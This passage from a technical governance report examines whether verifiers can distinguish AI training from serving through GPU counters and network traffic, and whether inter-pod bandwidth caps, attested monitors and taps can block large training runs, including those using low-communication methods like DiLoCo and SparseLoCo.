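A classifier can also learn the differences from labelled examples, without rules about how training should behave. Popeanga recorded packets from three data-centre applications and calculated 203 features of each flow. Standard machine-learning methods distinguished the three applications without error, and a neural network identified performance levels within one application with 95 per cent accuracy.

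The perfect score provides little evidence about AI workloads. The three applications, TaoBench, DjangoBench and Feedsim, imitate a data cache, a web application and a news feed, and none of them trains or serves a language model. Popeanga notes that applications in a data centre may be straightforward to identify because they differ so much. Training and serving the same model are much more alike than these applications are. The dissertation also used TCP, the usual protocol for internet traffic, while large training clusters mostly use RDMA, which lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory. Features specific to TCP would not carry over to RDMA traffic.

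Rahman and Tajdari directly tested whether nine NVML counters on each GPU could distinguish training from AI inference. Once a second, they recorded GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe. They did 1,404 runs on nine GPU models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation and rendering. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the GPU was doing.

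The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. For each 30-second window, the software calculates 166 features, such as the average and variability of each counter. Only about 27 of these describe PCIe traffic. The features designed to capture rhythm use power, utilisation and memory. The test therefore mainly covers how a GPU behaves while it computes, with some information about traffic.

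The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly as training or not. It found 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others. These figures come from runs that were not used to fit the classifier, though other runs of the same workload may have been. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld whole workloads, one at a time, accuracy on undisguised workloads averaged 97.6 per cent. Withholding a GPU model made little difference, with accuracy of at least 99.4 per cent on each one. When they withheld a type of disguise, average detection ranged from 43 to 100 per cent, depending on the type.

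If the false-positive rate of 3.1 per cent held in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, all of them serving, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 in any given window. A verifier could ignore alarms unless they persist or cover several connected GPUs. This would help if the errors are random, but not if certain kinds of serving consistently look like training. The verifier could also raise the probability of training needed to trigger an alarm, but would then miss more training runs.

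### How much of this success is due to traffic?

The classifier was especially good at detecting training on several GPUs, recognising at least 99.6 per cent of it even when it had not seen the type of disguise before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to communication patterns and report that the classifier learned to recognise all-gathers and reduce-scatters on NVLink. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink, and Rahman and Tajdari list its throughput among the additional signals that a stronger monitor could use. The classifier may have detected indirect effects, such as dips in power or utilisation while GPUs wait for data, so the result does not establish that traffic explains the high detection rate.

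The timing of the readings also suggests that communication rhythms contribute little to the accuracy. Accuracy was still 98.15 per cent with five-second windows, which contain about five readings each and are shorter than one training step of Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller models in the experiment can complete a step in less than a second, which is too short for one reading per second to resolve.

Rahman and Tajdari point instead to energy. Training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens because of the backward pass. The argument is physically sound, but an observer who doesn't know the number of tokens cannot calculate energy per token. A GPU that continuously processes long prompts can also be as busy as one that is training.

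Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of inference and other forward-only work on an H100 and compared their arithmetic intensity (operations per byte read from or written to memory) with that of training. The intensity of 101 configurations, or 35 per cent, fell within the training range. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a classifier needs to consider how the signals change over time.

They ran all of their experiments on single nodes with at most eight GPUs. They expect communication to keep multi-node training distinctive, but did not test this. In most multi-node systems, traffic to the network card passes over the GPU's PCIe link, so the PCIe counters would register both gradient exchanges and the all-to-alls of expert-parallel serving, which carry several times as much data on average. More traffic would therefore suggest that a GPU is active, but not necessarily that it is training.

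The range of serving workloads was narrow too. Rahman and Tajdari ran inference with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on one node, but they list serving many users at once, which is how most commercial services work, among the gaps in their data. The method also relies on readings from software that an operator may control and so could falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by measuring the current drawn by a single GPU. Their method identified training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy.

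### The missing test

No published test appears to compare training over many nodes with expert-parallel serving over many nodes. Verifiers most need this comparison because both workloads produce heavy traffic between servers and keep large groups of GPUs synchronised. A classifier that separates training from a chatbot on one server hasn't been tested on this distinction.

Suitable data are hard to obtain because companies keep the traffic of commercial workloads confidential and many academic clusters run few large jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* reports several months of monitoring, but the researchers could match jobs to individual GPUs only for the last ten days. They collected 343 samples of workloads that used more than one GPU. Only seven of these used more than one node, which is too few to train a classifier or measure its errors.

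A fair test would train and serve the same models on the same hardware, so that the classifier could not just learn to recognise a model or a type of GPU. The serving runs would have to include large expert-parallel groups under changing demand, separate prefill and decode machines, and batch inference without users. They should also use several serving programs, because the timing of the traffic depends on the software as well as the model. Si and colleagues note that preparing the network requests for an all-to-all can take the processor longer than the transfer itself.

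The researchers would also need to withhold entire layouts and serving programs from the classifier, as Rahman and Tajdari did with workloads. Additional windows from the same deployment add little evidence, because the classifier is likely to get them all right or all wrong. A test would need about 300 independent serving deployments without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of such deployments trigger one.

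## Can a bandwidth cap between pods block training and permit serving?

A verifier could enforce a bandwidth cap, a limit on the data rate between pods, to make a large training run too slow to be worthwhile. Replicas that train together have to exchange gradients, so a cap far below the rate they need would slow them down however they time or divide their messages. Serving replicas only need to receive prompts and return answers. The verifier would not have to interpret the traffic, but it would have to choose the cap and the pod size well and make sure that no data bypasses the cap.

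### From fixed sets to limits on existing networks

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a version of this in 2024 under the name "fixed set". In the design described by O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, the chips in a pod can connect at high speed only to each other, and the pod has very little bandwidth to anything outside it. A hardware root of trust, a protected component used to verify the rest of the system, secures this arrangement. The chips check for altered firmware or added chips and stop working if they find any. But accelerators in large clusters fail fairly often, so a set can't stay completely fixed.

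O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of every chip it exchanges data with. It will not connect to more than a permitted number of chips. A regulator could raise or lower that number depending on what the operator is allowed to do.

Scher and Thiergart put the limit in the network equipment instead of the chips, so that a verifier could apply it to accelerators already in use. They suggest a device with a physical switch that allows a pod either about 1 Mb/s or the usual 400 Gb/s. Inspectors would use cameras and occasional visits to confirm the switch's position and check for other connections. They would need access to the building but not to the code, model or data. Slower standard cables would not limit bandwidth enough, because even ordinary Ethernet cables usually carry at least 1 Gb/s. In 2024, Scher and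 Thiergart thought the equipment could be ready within two years. An operator could also remove it quickly, which would make it easy to lift the limit if large training runs become safe, but also to abandon the agreement.

According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of American export controls, the 2022 rules restricted chips partly by their interconnect speed, but the government dropped this criterion in 2023 because companies could game it too easily. That limit applied to the specifications of chips on sale, whereas a cap between pods would apply to the network an operator has installed.

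### How the calculation arrives at 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart's example is again Llama 3.1 405B, with one 128-GPU replica per pod. For serving, they start from Meta's published rate of about 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which scales to 40,000 on 128. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The pod therefore needs to receive

40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 KB/s.

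Decoding is slower and would send out only about 17 KB/s. Exchanging gradients takes 131 GB/s in each direction by their estimate, or 1.5 million times as much as the prompts.

A cap just below 131 GB/s would do little to block training, because developers can train with much less communication. Scher and Thiergart allow for replicas that exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them to a hundredth of their size. Together, these changes cut the bandwidth needed 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s. They call this allowance rough and a large source of error, since it multiplies results from separate experiments. To slow even this reduced-communication training about a hundredfold, they suggest a cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, which is about 1.5 times what the pod needs for serving.

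Under this cap, a single exchange of uncompressed gradients would take 75 days, compared with 6.2 seconds for a whole training step in Meta's run. The low-communication version would exchange 8.1 GB after every 100 steps. Computing those steps takes about ten minutes, but the exchange would take 18 hours. One pod working alone could do the same computation in 22 hours, so a cluster of 128 pods would train hardly faster than a single pod. With 1,280 pods, training could be about 12 times as fast as with one, provided the model learned as much per token from the larger batches.

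The cap has no effect on training inside one pod. A pod of 128 GPUs would need six years or more to perform 10^25 operations, but a pod of 128 accelerators five times as fast would need about 15 months. Any limit on pod size would therefore have to account for computing power as well as the number of accelerators.

Scher and Thiergart also consider an operator who secretly trains one very deep model across 128 pods with pipeline parallelism. If the model represents each token by 5,000 values of 16 bits, each stage must send the next 10 KB per token, and a 1 Mb/s link carries only 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the data a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The margin is much smaller than for ordinary data parallelism, because an activation vector is only a few thousand to tens of thousands of times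 larger than the code for one token. Scher and Thiergart warn that sparser activations could reduce the margin further.

### Does modern serving fit under the cap?

The 85 KB/s comes from a dense model. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a pod can process many more tokens per second. DeepSeek's published figures imply that its service used an average of about 760 GPUs for prefill and 1,050 for decode. A 128-GPU pod with the same ratio of prefill to decode GPUs would receive about 500,000 tokens per second and produce 140,000. At 17 bits per token, that is 1.1 MB/s in, about eight times the suggested cap, and 0.29 MB/s out, about twice the cap.

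*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) makes a similar estimate for newer hardware, assuming 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, a model the same size as DeepSeek-V3. At two bytes per token, serving requires 1.4 MB/s. Training such a model would require about 134 GB/s in each direction if a step took ten seconds, almost the same as for Llama 3.1 405B. Serving therefore requires more than ten times as much bandwidth as in Scher and Thiergart's example, while the requirement for training has hardly changed.

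Formatting adds much more. In the 2026 research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calculates the output of a 256-GPU cluster that serves a model at DeepSeek's rates. A common streaming format sends each token in its own message of about 250 bytes, which includes an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name, so the cluster sends 96 MB/s. A pod of 128 GPUs would send half of that, 48 MB/s, which is more than economical training needs.

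| Traffic of one pod in its busier direction | Rate | Multiple of a 1 Mb/s cap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompt tokens at 17 bits | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek's mix of prefill and decode, tokens at 17 bits | 1.1 MB/s | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on 72 newer GPUs, tokens at two bytes | 1.4 MB/s | 12 |
| Training with the 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 MB/s | 105 |
| Cankaya's example, scaled to 128 GPUs, formatted output | 48 MB/s | 385 |
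| Ordinary data-parallel training | 131 GB/s | 1,050,000 |

An operator could avoid the formatting overhead by sending bare tokens out of the pod and adding the rest on a server outside it. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could shrink the tokens further, and they suggest setting a separate limit for each direction. A pod with DeepSeek's mix of work would then need about 1.1 MB/s in and 0.3 MB/s out. Training needs the same bandwidth both ways, so the outward limit would determine its speed, and the economical run would be more than 40 times slower than without a cap. A usable cap still seems possible for text, but with a much smaller margin than the factor of 1.5 million suggests.

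Images and video are harder to accommodate. Scher and Thiergart say a cap might prevent models from generating them, and suggest limiting most pods to text and monitoring the others more closely. The cap could also apply only to data leaving the pod, so that users could still send images to a model that answers in text.

The cap also changes how an operator has to arrange a text service. For example, sending KV caches from prefill machines to decode machines becomes impractical across a capped link. The table shows how long the cache of an 8,192-token prompt takes to transfer under Scher and Thiergart's cap and under a cap eight times as high.

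| Model | Size of the cache | At 1 Mb/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 GB | 77 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 2.7 GB | 6 hours | 45 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.2 GB | 9.4 hours | 70 minutes |

On a normal 400 Gb/s link, these transfers take less than a tenth of a second. Under the cap, prefill and decode machines that work together would have to be in the same pod, along with the disks that store caches for later reuse. The service would also have to send each returning user to the pod that holds the earlier conversation, or another pod would have to process it again. More than half of the input tokens in DeepSeek's figures were already in the cache, so reprocessing them would more than double the prefill work.

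Expert parallelism also has to stay within a pod. DeepSeek's decode groups send about 10 MB of all-to-all traffic for each token. If a group's experts were split evenly between two pods, about half of this traffic would cross the capped link, and at 1 Mb/s each pod could produce only one token every 40 seconds. An operator who did not want to shrink such groups would have to negotiate for larger pods. A cap can therefore permit serving in principle but make it more expensive by an amount that only the operator knows.

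### Loading a model through the cap

Loading Llama 3.1 405B under the cap would take 75 days, as long as a full gradient exchange, because the parameters are as large as the gradients. A pod that took that long to start would be useless, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed at intervals, for example once every 48 hours. A single 400 Gb/s link could then load the model in 16 seconds.

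Two pods could use the same opening to exchange training updates. But at 6.2 seconds per step, they would run about 28,000 steps between openings, while Scher and Thiergart's calculation allows 100 between exchanges. Replicas that train separately for that long may no longer combine well.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest other remedies. A verifier could judge traffic volume over a longer period or make exceptions for rare bursts. The operator could also send the parameters first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that they may enter the pod. They also point out that loading a model only moves data into the pod. This suggests a stricter rule that allows full speed only for incoming data. A new model could then arrive within seconds, while a pod that was secretly training would still have to send its gradients out at the capped rate. If the pod kept a copy of the parameters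 on its own disks, the operator could restart it after a failure without lifting the cap again.

### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real hardware, in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two nodes from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two 80 GB A100 GPUs. A 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link joined the nodes. The GPUs inside a node communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s, because this version of the A100 had no NVLink connection.

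For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts language model based on Mixtral, both with fully sharded data parallelism. For serving, they ran Llama 2 70B on one node with vLLM, and also ran an image generator (Stable Diffusion XL) and a video generator (Wan 2.2).

| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s |
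| Text serving | about 10 KB/s |
| Image generation, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation, five-second clips | less than images, with longer gaps |

Software on each node read the network counters and sent the values to a database every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mostly plotted five-minute averages, which made the training traffic look steady although it came in many short bursts. One of their charts shows about 1 GB/s for training instead of 2 to 3 GB/s. This hardly affects the result because either figure is at least a thousand times the limit they chose.

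That limit was 1 MB/s, with a second alert if a node sent more than 2 GB in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the values mainly by looking at the measurements and graphs. Training far exceeded 1 MB/s, and all three kinds of serving stayed below it once the models had loaded. They state that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would also prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. The traffic they report comes from runs at full speed, but a job that needs 2 GB/s would take about 2,000 times as long under the cap, which supports their claim.

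The training runs used more bandwidth than necessary. For Llama 3.1 8B, sharding over all four GPUs sends about 36 GB out of each node per step, assuming ring collectives and 16-bit numbers. If each node had kept a complete copy of the model and exchanged only gradients, it would have sent about 16 GB, which is still far above the limit.

A more important weakness is that the text service had no reason to use the network between the nodes. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and just fits in one node's 160 GB. The 10 KB/s therefore consists of requests, answers and background traffic, although one chart labels it "distributed inference". Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test tensor or expert parallelism between nodes, which makes the traffic of large serving systems resemble training traffic.

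By a rough calculation, serving the same model across all four GPUs would have set off the alert with either tensor or pipeline parallelism. The load used to compare text with images was one request every two seconds, with answers of about 500 words, which is about 325 output tokens per second. At that load, the all-reduces for tensor parallelism in a ring of four GPUs would have sent 3.9 MB per token out of each node, or about 1.3 GB/s, which is nearly as much traffic as training produced. Pipeline parallelism would have sent about 32 KB per token, or 10 MB/s.

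The prototype therefore confirms that serving needs little bandwidth between pods if each replica fits in one pod, which here was a node with two GPUs. It does not test whether an operator can serve the largest models efficiently in pods small enough to prevent large training runs.

The 1 MB/s limit also does not carry over to larger pods. The image generator used at most four GPUs and reached 700 KB/s. At the same rate per GPU, a pod of 128 would send at least 22 MB/s, more than the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart want to prevent. Even on the small cluster, an image service running at its peak rate for an hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the volume alert. The images were roughly 1.4 MB each, so stronger compression would reduce the traffic, but with some loss of image quality.

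Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the cluster as unrealistic and the workloads as basic, and note that production systems may use several kinds of parallelism at once. They propose starting with a cap of 1 to 10 Mb/s, which the verifier and operator could raise if a service needed more. Operators would then have a reason to overstate their needs, so the verifier would need some independent knowledge of how much bandwidth a service uses.

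### Who has to trust the readings?

Bandwidth caps and alerts are only as reliable as the devices that enforce the caps and count the traffic. In the prototype's protocol, the operator installs the verifier's monitoring software and claims that it covers every link between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings. An operator who controls the measuring equipment could falsify its readings, so the strength of the evidence depends on who controls each part of the equipment.

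| Method | What the verifier learns | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software run by the operator | volume and rate on each monitored link | the operator, its servers and its list of links |
| Attested counters | the same, signed by the device | the device's keys and firmware, and the list of links |
| Limiter on a separate network processor | that traffic stays below the cap | the limiter, and that all traffic passes through it |
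| Physical tap | timing, addresses and a fingerprint of the content | the tap, and that no link bypasses it |

Software is the cheapest option. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, with no new hardware, but they consider their own version trivial to deceive. It monitored only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, while a complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the networks used for administration. Software is best suited to a company that wants to show good faith, or to a cloud provider that monitors its tenants and controls the machines.

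Attestation makes the readings harder to alter. A protected part of the device signs each reading with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. This proves which device produced the reading, but the operator could still have left other devices undeclared. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, as O'Gara and colleagues note, so a verifier would still have to inspect the wiring.

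Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary counters, which track its NVLink and PCIe traffic, according to Ansari. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an unwilling operator. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. A stronger design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the accelerator and the outside world, where it could monitor or restrict all communication. Nobody has published how much this would slow the accelerator. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and four more years before enough chips have them.

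A limiter can work without reports from the accelerators. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Amodo, a British engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit each server tray's bandwidth. A DPU is a network card with its own processor cores and memory, so the verifier could control the limiter's software without controlling the server. A limiter only has to count bytes and delay or drop packets, so the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. The verifier learns less than it would from a monitor, but the cap restricts traffic without the verifier having to react to an alert.

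O'Gara and colleagues propose enforcing the boundary with encryption. Accelerators would encrypt all data they send, and only chips with the right keys could read it. Whoever issued the keys would decide which chips could work together. The H100 already has hardware to encrypt PCIe traffic, but NVLink would probably need its own.

Physical taps give the verifier the most information. Cankaya describes an optical tap connected to a device that records the time, the packet headers and a hash of the content, which is a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the content. The operator keeps the data. The verifier can later pick a hash and ask for the matching data in a secure facility, where software checks whether it fits the declared workload without the verifier receiving the content directly. The operator can put a second tap on the first one's output to make sure that the first sends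 nothing else.

Cankaya estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the data centre costs. Tapping the optical links between accelerators would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and the taps could record only random samples because of the volume of traffic. Copper links inside a rack are much harder to tap, so traffic inside Nvidia's newer systems, which connect 72 GPUs with copper, would stay hidden. This matters less for a cap between pods, since the links between racks are usually optical.

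Bench tests at 400 Gb/s suggest that different hardware suits limiting traffic and recording it. In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with 32 processor cores could hash traffic at nearly full speed for packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not for the smallest packets. An Nvidia BlueField-3, a DPU with 16 cores, could not keep up using any of the tested methods. Its built-in encryption hardware reached only 162 Gb/s because the data had to pass through memory twice. Putting a 32-core server on every link would take up a lot of space.

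A cap would make it much easier to record all the traffic leaving a pod. At 1 Mb/s, a pod can send at most 10.8 GB per day, which fits on a small disk. The operator could store all of it, and the verifier could hash all of it with ordinary equipment. Recording would also allow a somewhat higher cap, because the verifier could check whether the extra traffic consisted of images or formatted answers.

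## Does training that communicates less often still stand out?

Scher and Thiergart set their suggested cap as low as 1 Mb/s because replicas do not have to exchange gradients at every step. Engineers have developed several training methods that exchange much less data, mostly to train one model across data centres far apart or on machines with ordinary internet connections. Some make exchanges rarer, some split them into parts, and some use fewer bits for each value, and each approach changes the traffic differently.

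### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle with four parts:

1. All replicas start with the same parameters.
2. Each replica trains on its own data for H steps, called local steps, and sends nothing to the other replicas.
3. Each replica calculates how much every parameter has changed since the start of the cycle, and the replicas average these changes.
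4. An outer optimizer applies the average change to the shared starting parameters, and all replicas continue from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and four replicas move it to 1.02, 1.06, 1.06 and 1.10. The average change is +0.06, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.06. DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses momentum, which also takes earlier cycles into account. If those cycles raised the parameter too, its new value is somewhat above 1.06. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave better models than plain averaging.

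The list of changes has one entry per parameter, so an exchange is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange. Replicas exchange these lists only once every H steps, which divides the average traffic between them by H. Traffic inside a replica stays the same. Ideally, each replica runs on accelerators in one place with fast links, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025).

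With H = 100, replicas of Llama 3.1 405B would exchange 810 GB about every ten minutes instead of every 6.2 seconds. This pattern would be harder to detect with some methods. LLMPrism groups GPUs into jobs from one minute of flow records, and most minutes would contain no traffic between replicas, so the 128 replicas would look like 128 separate jobs. Simple counters would work better than before, because even one-minute averages clearly show a ten-minute cycle.

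### Sending the model in parts

DiLoCo lowers average traffic but not the peak, because the replicas still exchange all the parameters at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of three layers and exchanges them in turn. With two fragments and 100 local steps between exchanges of each fragment (H = 100), the replicas would exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the peak falls to an eighth of DiLoCo's while the total stays the same.

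The replicas also keep training while they exchange a fragment, and merge the result a few steps later. Each exchange can therefore take longer and use a lower data rate. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2 per cent.

Google's more recent version makes the traffic almost continuous. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) splits the model into 24 fragments of nearly equal size and sets H to 24, so every step sends one fragment and returns another. The replicas communicate through a group of servers without accelerators and do not wait for each other. The aim was to keep training when hardware fails.

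This removes the large bursts, and the replicas' cycles no longer have to stay aligned. SkeletonHunter relies on that alignment to group network cards. In one test the slowest replicas ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, before the researchers added further variation. An observer who looked only for accelerators exchanging data directly would also miss the link between replicas. But data still flows steadily in both directions between every replica and the same servers.

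### Sending fewer bits

Compression reduces the size of each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo sends each change as a 4-bit number, a quarter of the usual 16 bits. Douillard and colleagues also tried sending only some of the changes and setting the rest to zero, but this made the model worse.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) presents SparseLoCo, which avoids this problem by having each replica keep a record of what it has not sent. The replica adds the unsent part, slightly reduced, to its next set of changes, so a small but persistent change is eventually sent. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

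In their set-up, a replica divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest from each. Each change sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, which is 146 times fewer than at 32 bits per value and 73 times fewer than at 16. Lidin and colleagues calculate that perfect coding of the positions would need about 7.4 bits each, which would shrink the exchange by only another third. To save much more, a replica would have to send fewer values or use a different method.

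### One model under each method

The table applies these methods to Llama 3.1 405B, with 128 replicas and a training step of 6.2 seconds. It shows how much each replica sends, assuming 16-bit values where the method doesn't compress them. The peak assumes that an exchange must finish within one step. An operator could lower the peak by waiting for the exchange or overlapping it with more steps.

| Method | Size of each exchange | Interval | Peak rate | Average rate |
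|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data parallelism | 810 GB | 6.2 s | 131 GB/s | 131 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 810 GB | 10 min | 131 GB/s | 1.3 GB/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 42 fragments | 19 GB | 15 s | 3.1 GB/s | 1.3 GB/s |
| The same with 4-bit values | 4.8 GB | 15 s | 0.8 GB/s | 0.33 GB/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, H = 24, 24 fragments | 34 GB | 6.2 s | 5.4 GB/s | 5.4 GB/s |
| SparseLoCo, H = 30 | 11 GB | 3 min | 1.8 GB/s | 60 MB/s |
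| Scher and Thiergart's allowance | 8.1 GB | 10 min | 1.3 GB/s | 13 MB/s |

All of these averages are far above 1 Mb/s (0.125 MB/s). But a 128-GPU pod serving text at DeepSeek's rates sends about 48 MB/s of formatted output, nearly as much as SparseLoCo, so average volume distinguishes SparseLoCo training from serving only if the operator adds the formatting outside the pod.

### Evidence that the models learn as well

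Experiments by Douillard and colleagues in 2023 showed that the idea worked on very small models. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly. With eight workers and 500 local steps, a 150-million-parameter model reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computing. Lengthening the interval from 50 to 1,000 local steps raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent. INTELLECT-1 extended the approach to 10 billion parameters in 2024.

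Later experiments used larger models and many more tokens. The table gives one result from each work.

| Work | Parameters | Replicas | Local steps | Result | Data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | perplexity 15.02 | 15.30 |
| Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | loss 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026 | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 69.8 on text tests | 70.1 |
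| Lidin and colleagues, 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 67.1 on MMLU | no matched run |

The 2025 paper also tested models of up to 4 billion parameters. Streaming DiLoCo with 100 local steps was slightly worse than data parallelism on small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found comparable results for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models. After fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter model scored lower than its data-parallel counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8). These differences go in opposite directions, so they don't show a consistent loss of quality.

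Covenant-72B is the largest run of this kind that Lidin and colleagues know of. It used about 1.1 trillion tokens, and each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1, slightly above two models of similar size trained in single clusters, Llama 2 70B (65.6) and LLM360 K2 (65.5). On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, it scored 80.6, below Llama 2 (84.3) and K2 (82.9). Those models were trained on different data and more tokens, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that the method works at this size but not how much it reduces quality.

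The other large run in their comparison trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, using a different method that compresses the exchange at every step. The checkpoint they tested scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what guessing would give, while the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7.

Even Covenant-72B is small by the standards of the rules it might affect. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and an eightieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

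Low-communication training is also largely untested with as many replicas as the Llama example's 128. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributors per exchange. Douillard and colleagues tried up to 64 replicas in 2023, but only with the 150-million-parameter model. Going from eight replicas to 64 took eight times as much data and computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. If large models behaved the same way, most of the added accelerators would be wasted. Douillard and colleagues suggest that averaging may harm larger models less, so this result may be too pessimistic for them.

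### Do the savings multiply?

Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold allowance multiplies the savings from rarer exchanges by the savings from compression. The newer runs support this multiplication for the volume that a replica sends. Douillard and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with data parallelism, which exchanged 4,418 TB, and with Streaming DiLoCo, which exchanged 11 TB. This 400-fold reduction is what 100 local steps and fourfold compression should give, and both models reached the same loss.

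Covenant-72B combined 30 local steps with the 146-fold compression, which reduced communication about 4,400-fold compared with exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step. The reduction is about 2,200-fold against Scher and Thiergart's baseline of 16-bit gradients. Their allowance is four to five times the reduction achieved by this run, the largest published, so it now looks cautious but not excessive.

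The saving is much smaller for the data a replica receives. A ring sums the gradients as it passes them between replicas, so each replica receives hardly more data when others join. SparseLoCo replicas each select different entries, and Lidin and colleagues had every participant download all the others' selections, so downloads grew with the number of participants. In Covenant-72B, each participant uploaded about 2 GB per exchange but, with 17 contributors, downloaded about 32 GB.

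With 128 replicas of Llama 3.1 405B, each replica would send 11 GB but receive 1.4 TB per exchange. That is more than the 810 GB a server would return if it averaged uncompressed 16-bit changes. A server could also add up the compressed changes and return the sum, but the sum would have many more non-zero entries than each replica's selection. A verifier who limits traffic in both directions therefore has a larger margin than one would estimate from the outgoing figures alone.

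These volumes seem too large for the timings Lidin and colleagues report. They describe 20 minutes of computing followed by 70 seconds of communication, over links of at most 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB would take more than two minutes and downloading 32 GB more than eight. Either the links were faster than stated or much of the transfer took place outside the 70 seconds.

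Some combinations also make training unstable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use Streaming DiLoCo's overlap without its fragments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss rose out of control after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The paper concludes that the fragments are crucial to keeping the overlap stable. The fragments don't reduce the total volume, so an estimate of total savings should not count them as another factor.

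### The July 2026 test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo on their two-node prototype. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary sharding across all four GPUs, then with DiLoCo, using one replica per node and 500 local steps between exchanges. In the DiLoCo run, the all-gathers and reduce-scatters stayed inside each node.

Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady 2 GB/s, there was no traffic except for occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s. Those spikes were at least 150 times the prototype's limit of 1 MB/s and triggered its alert. They would also have triggered the hourly alert at 2 GB, since even one 16-bit exchange of this model is 16 GB.

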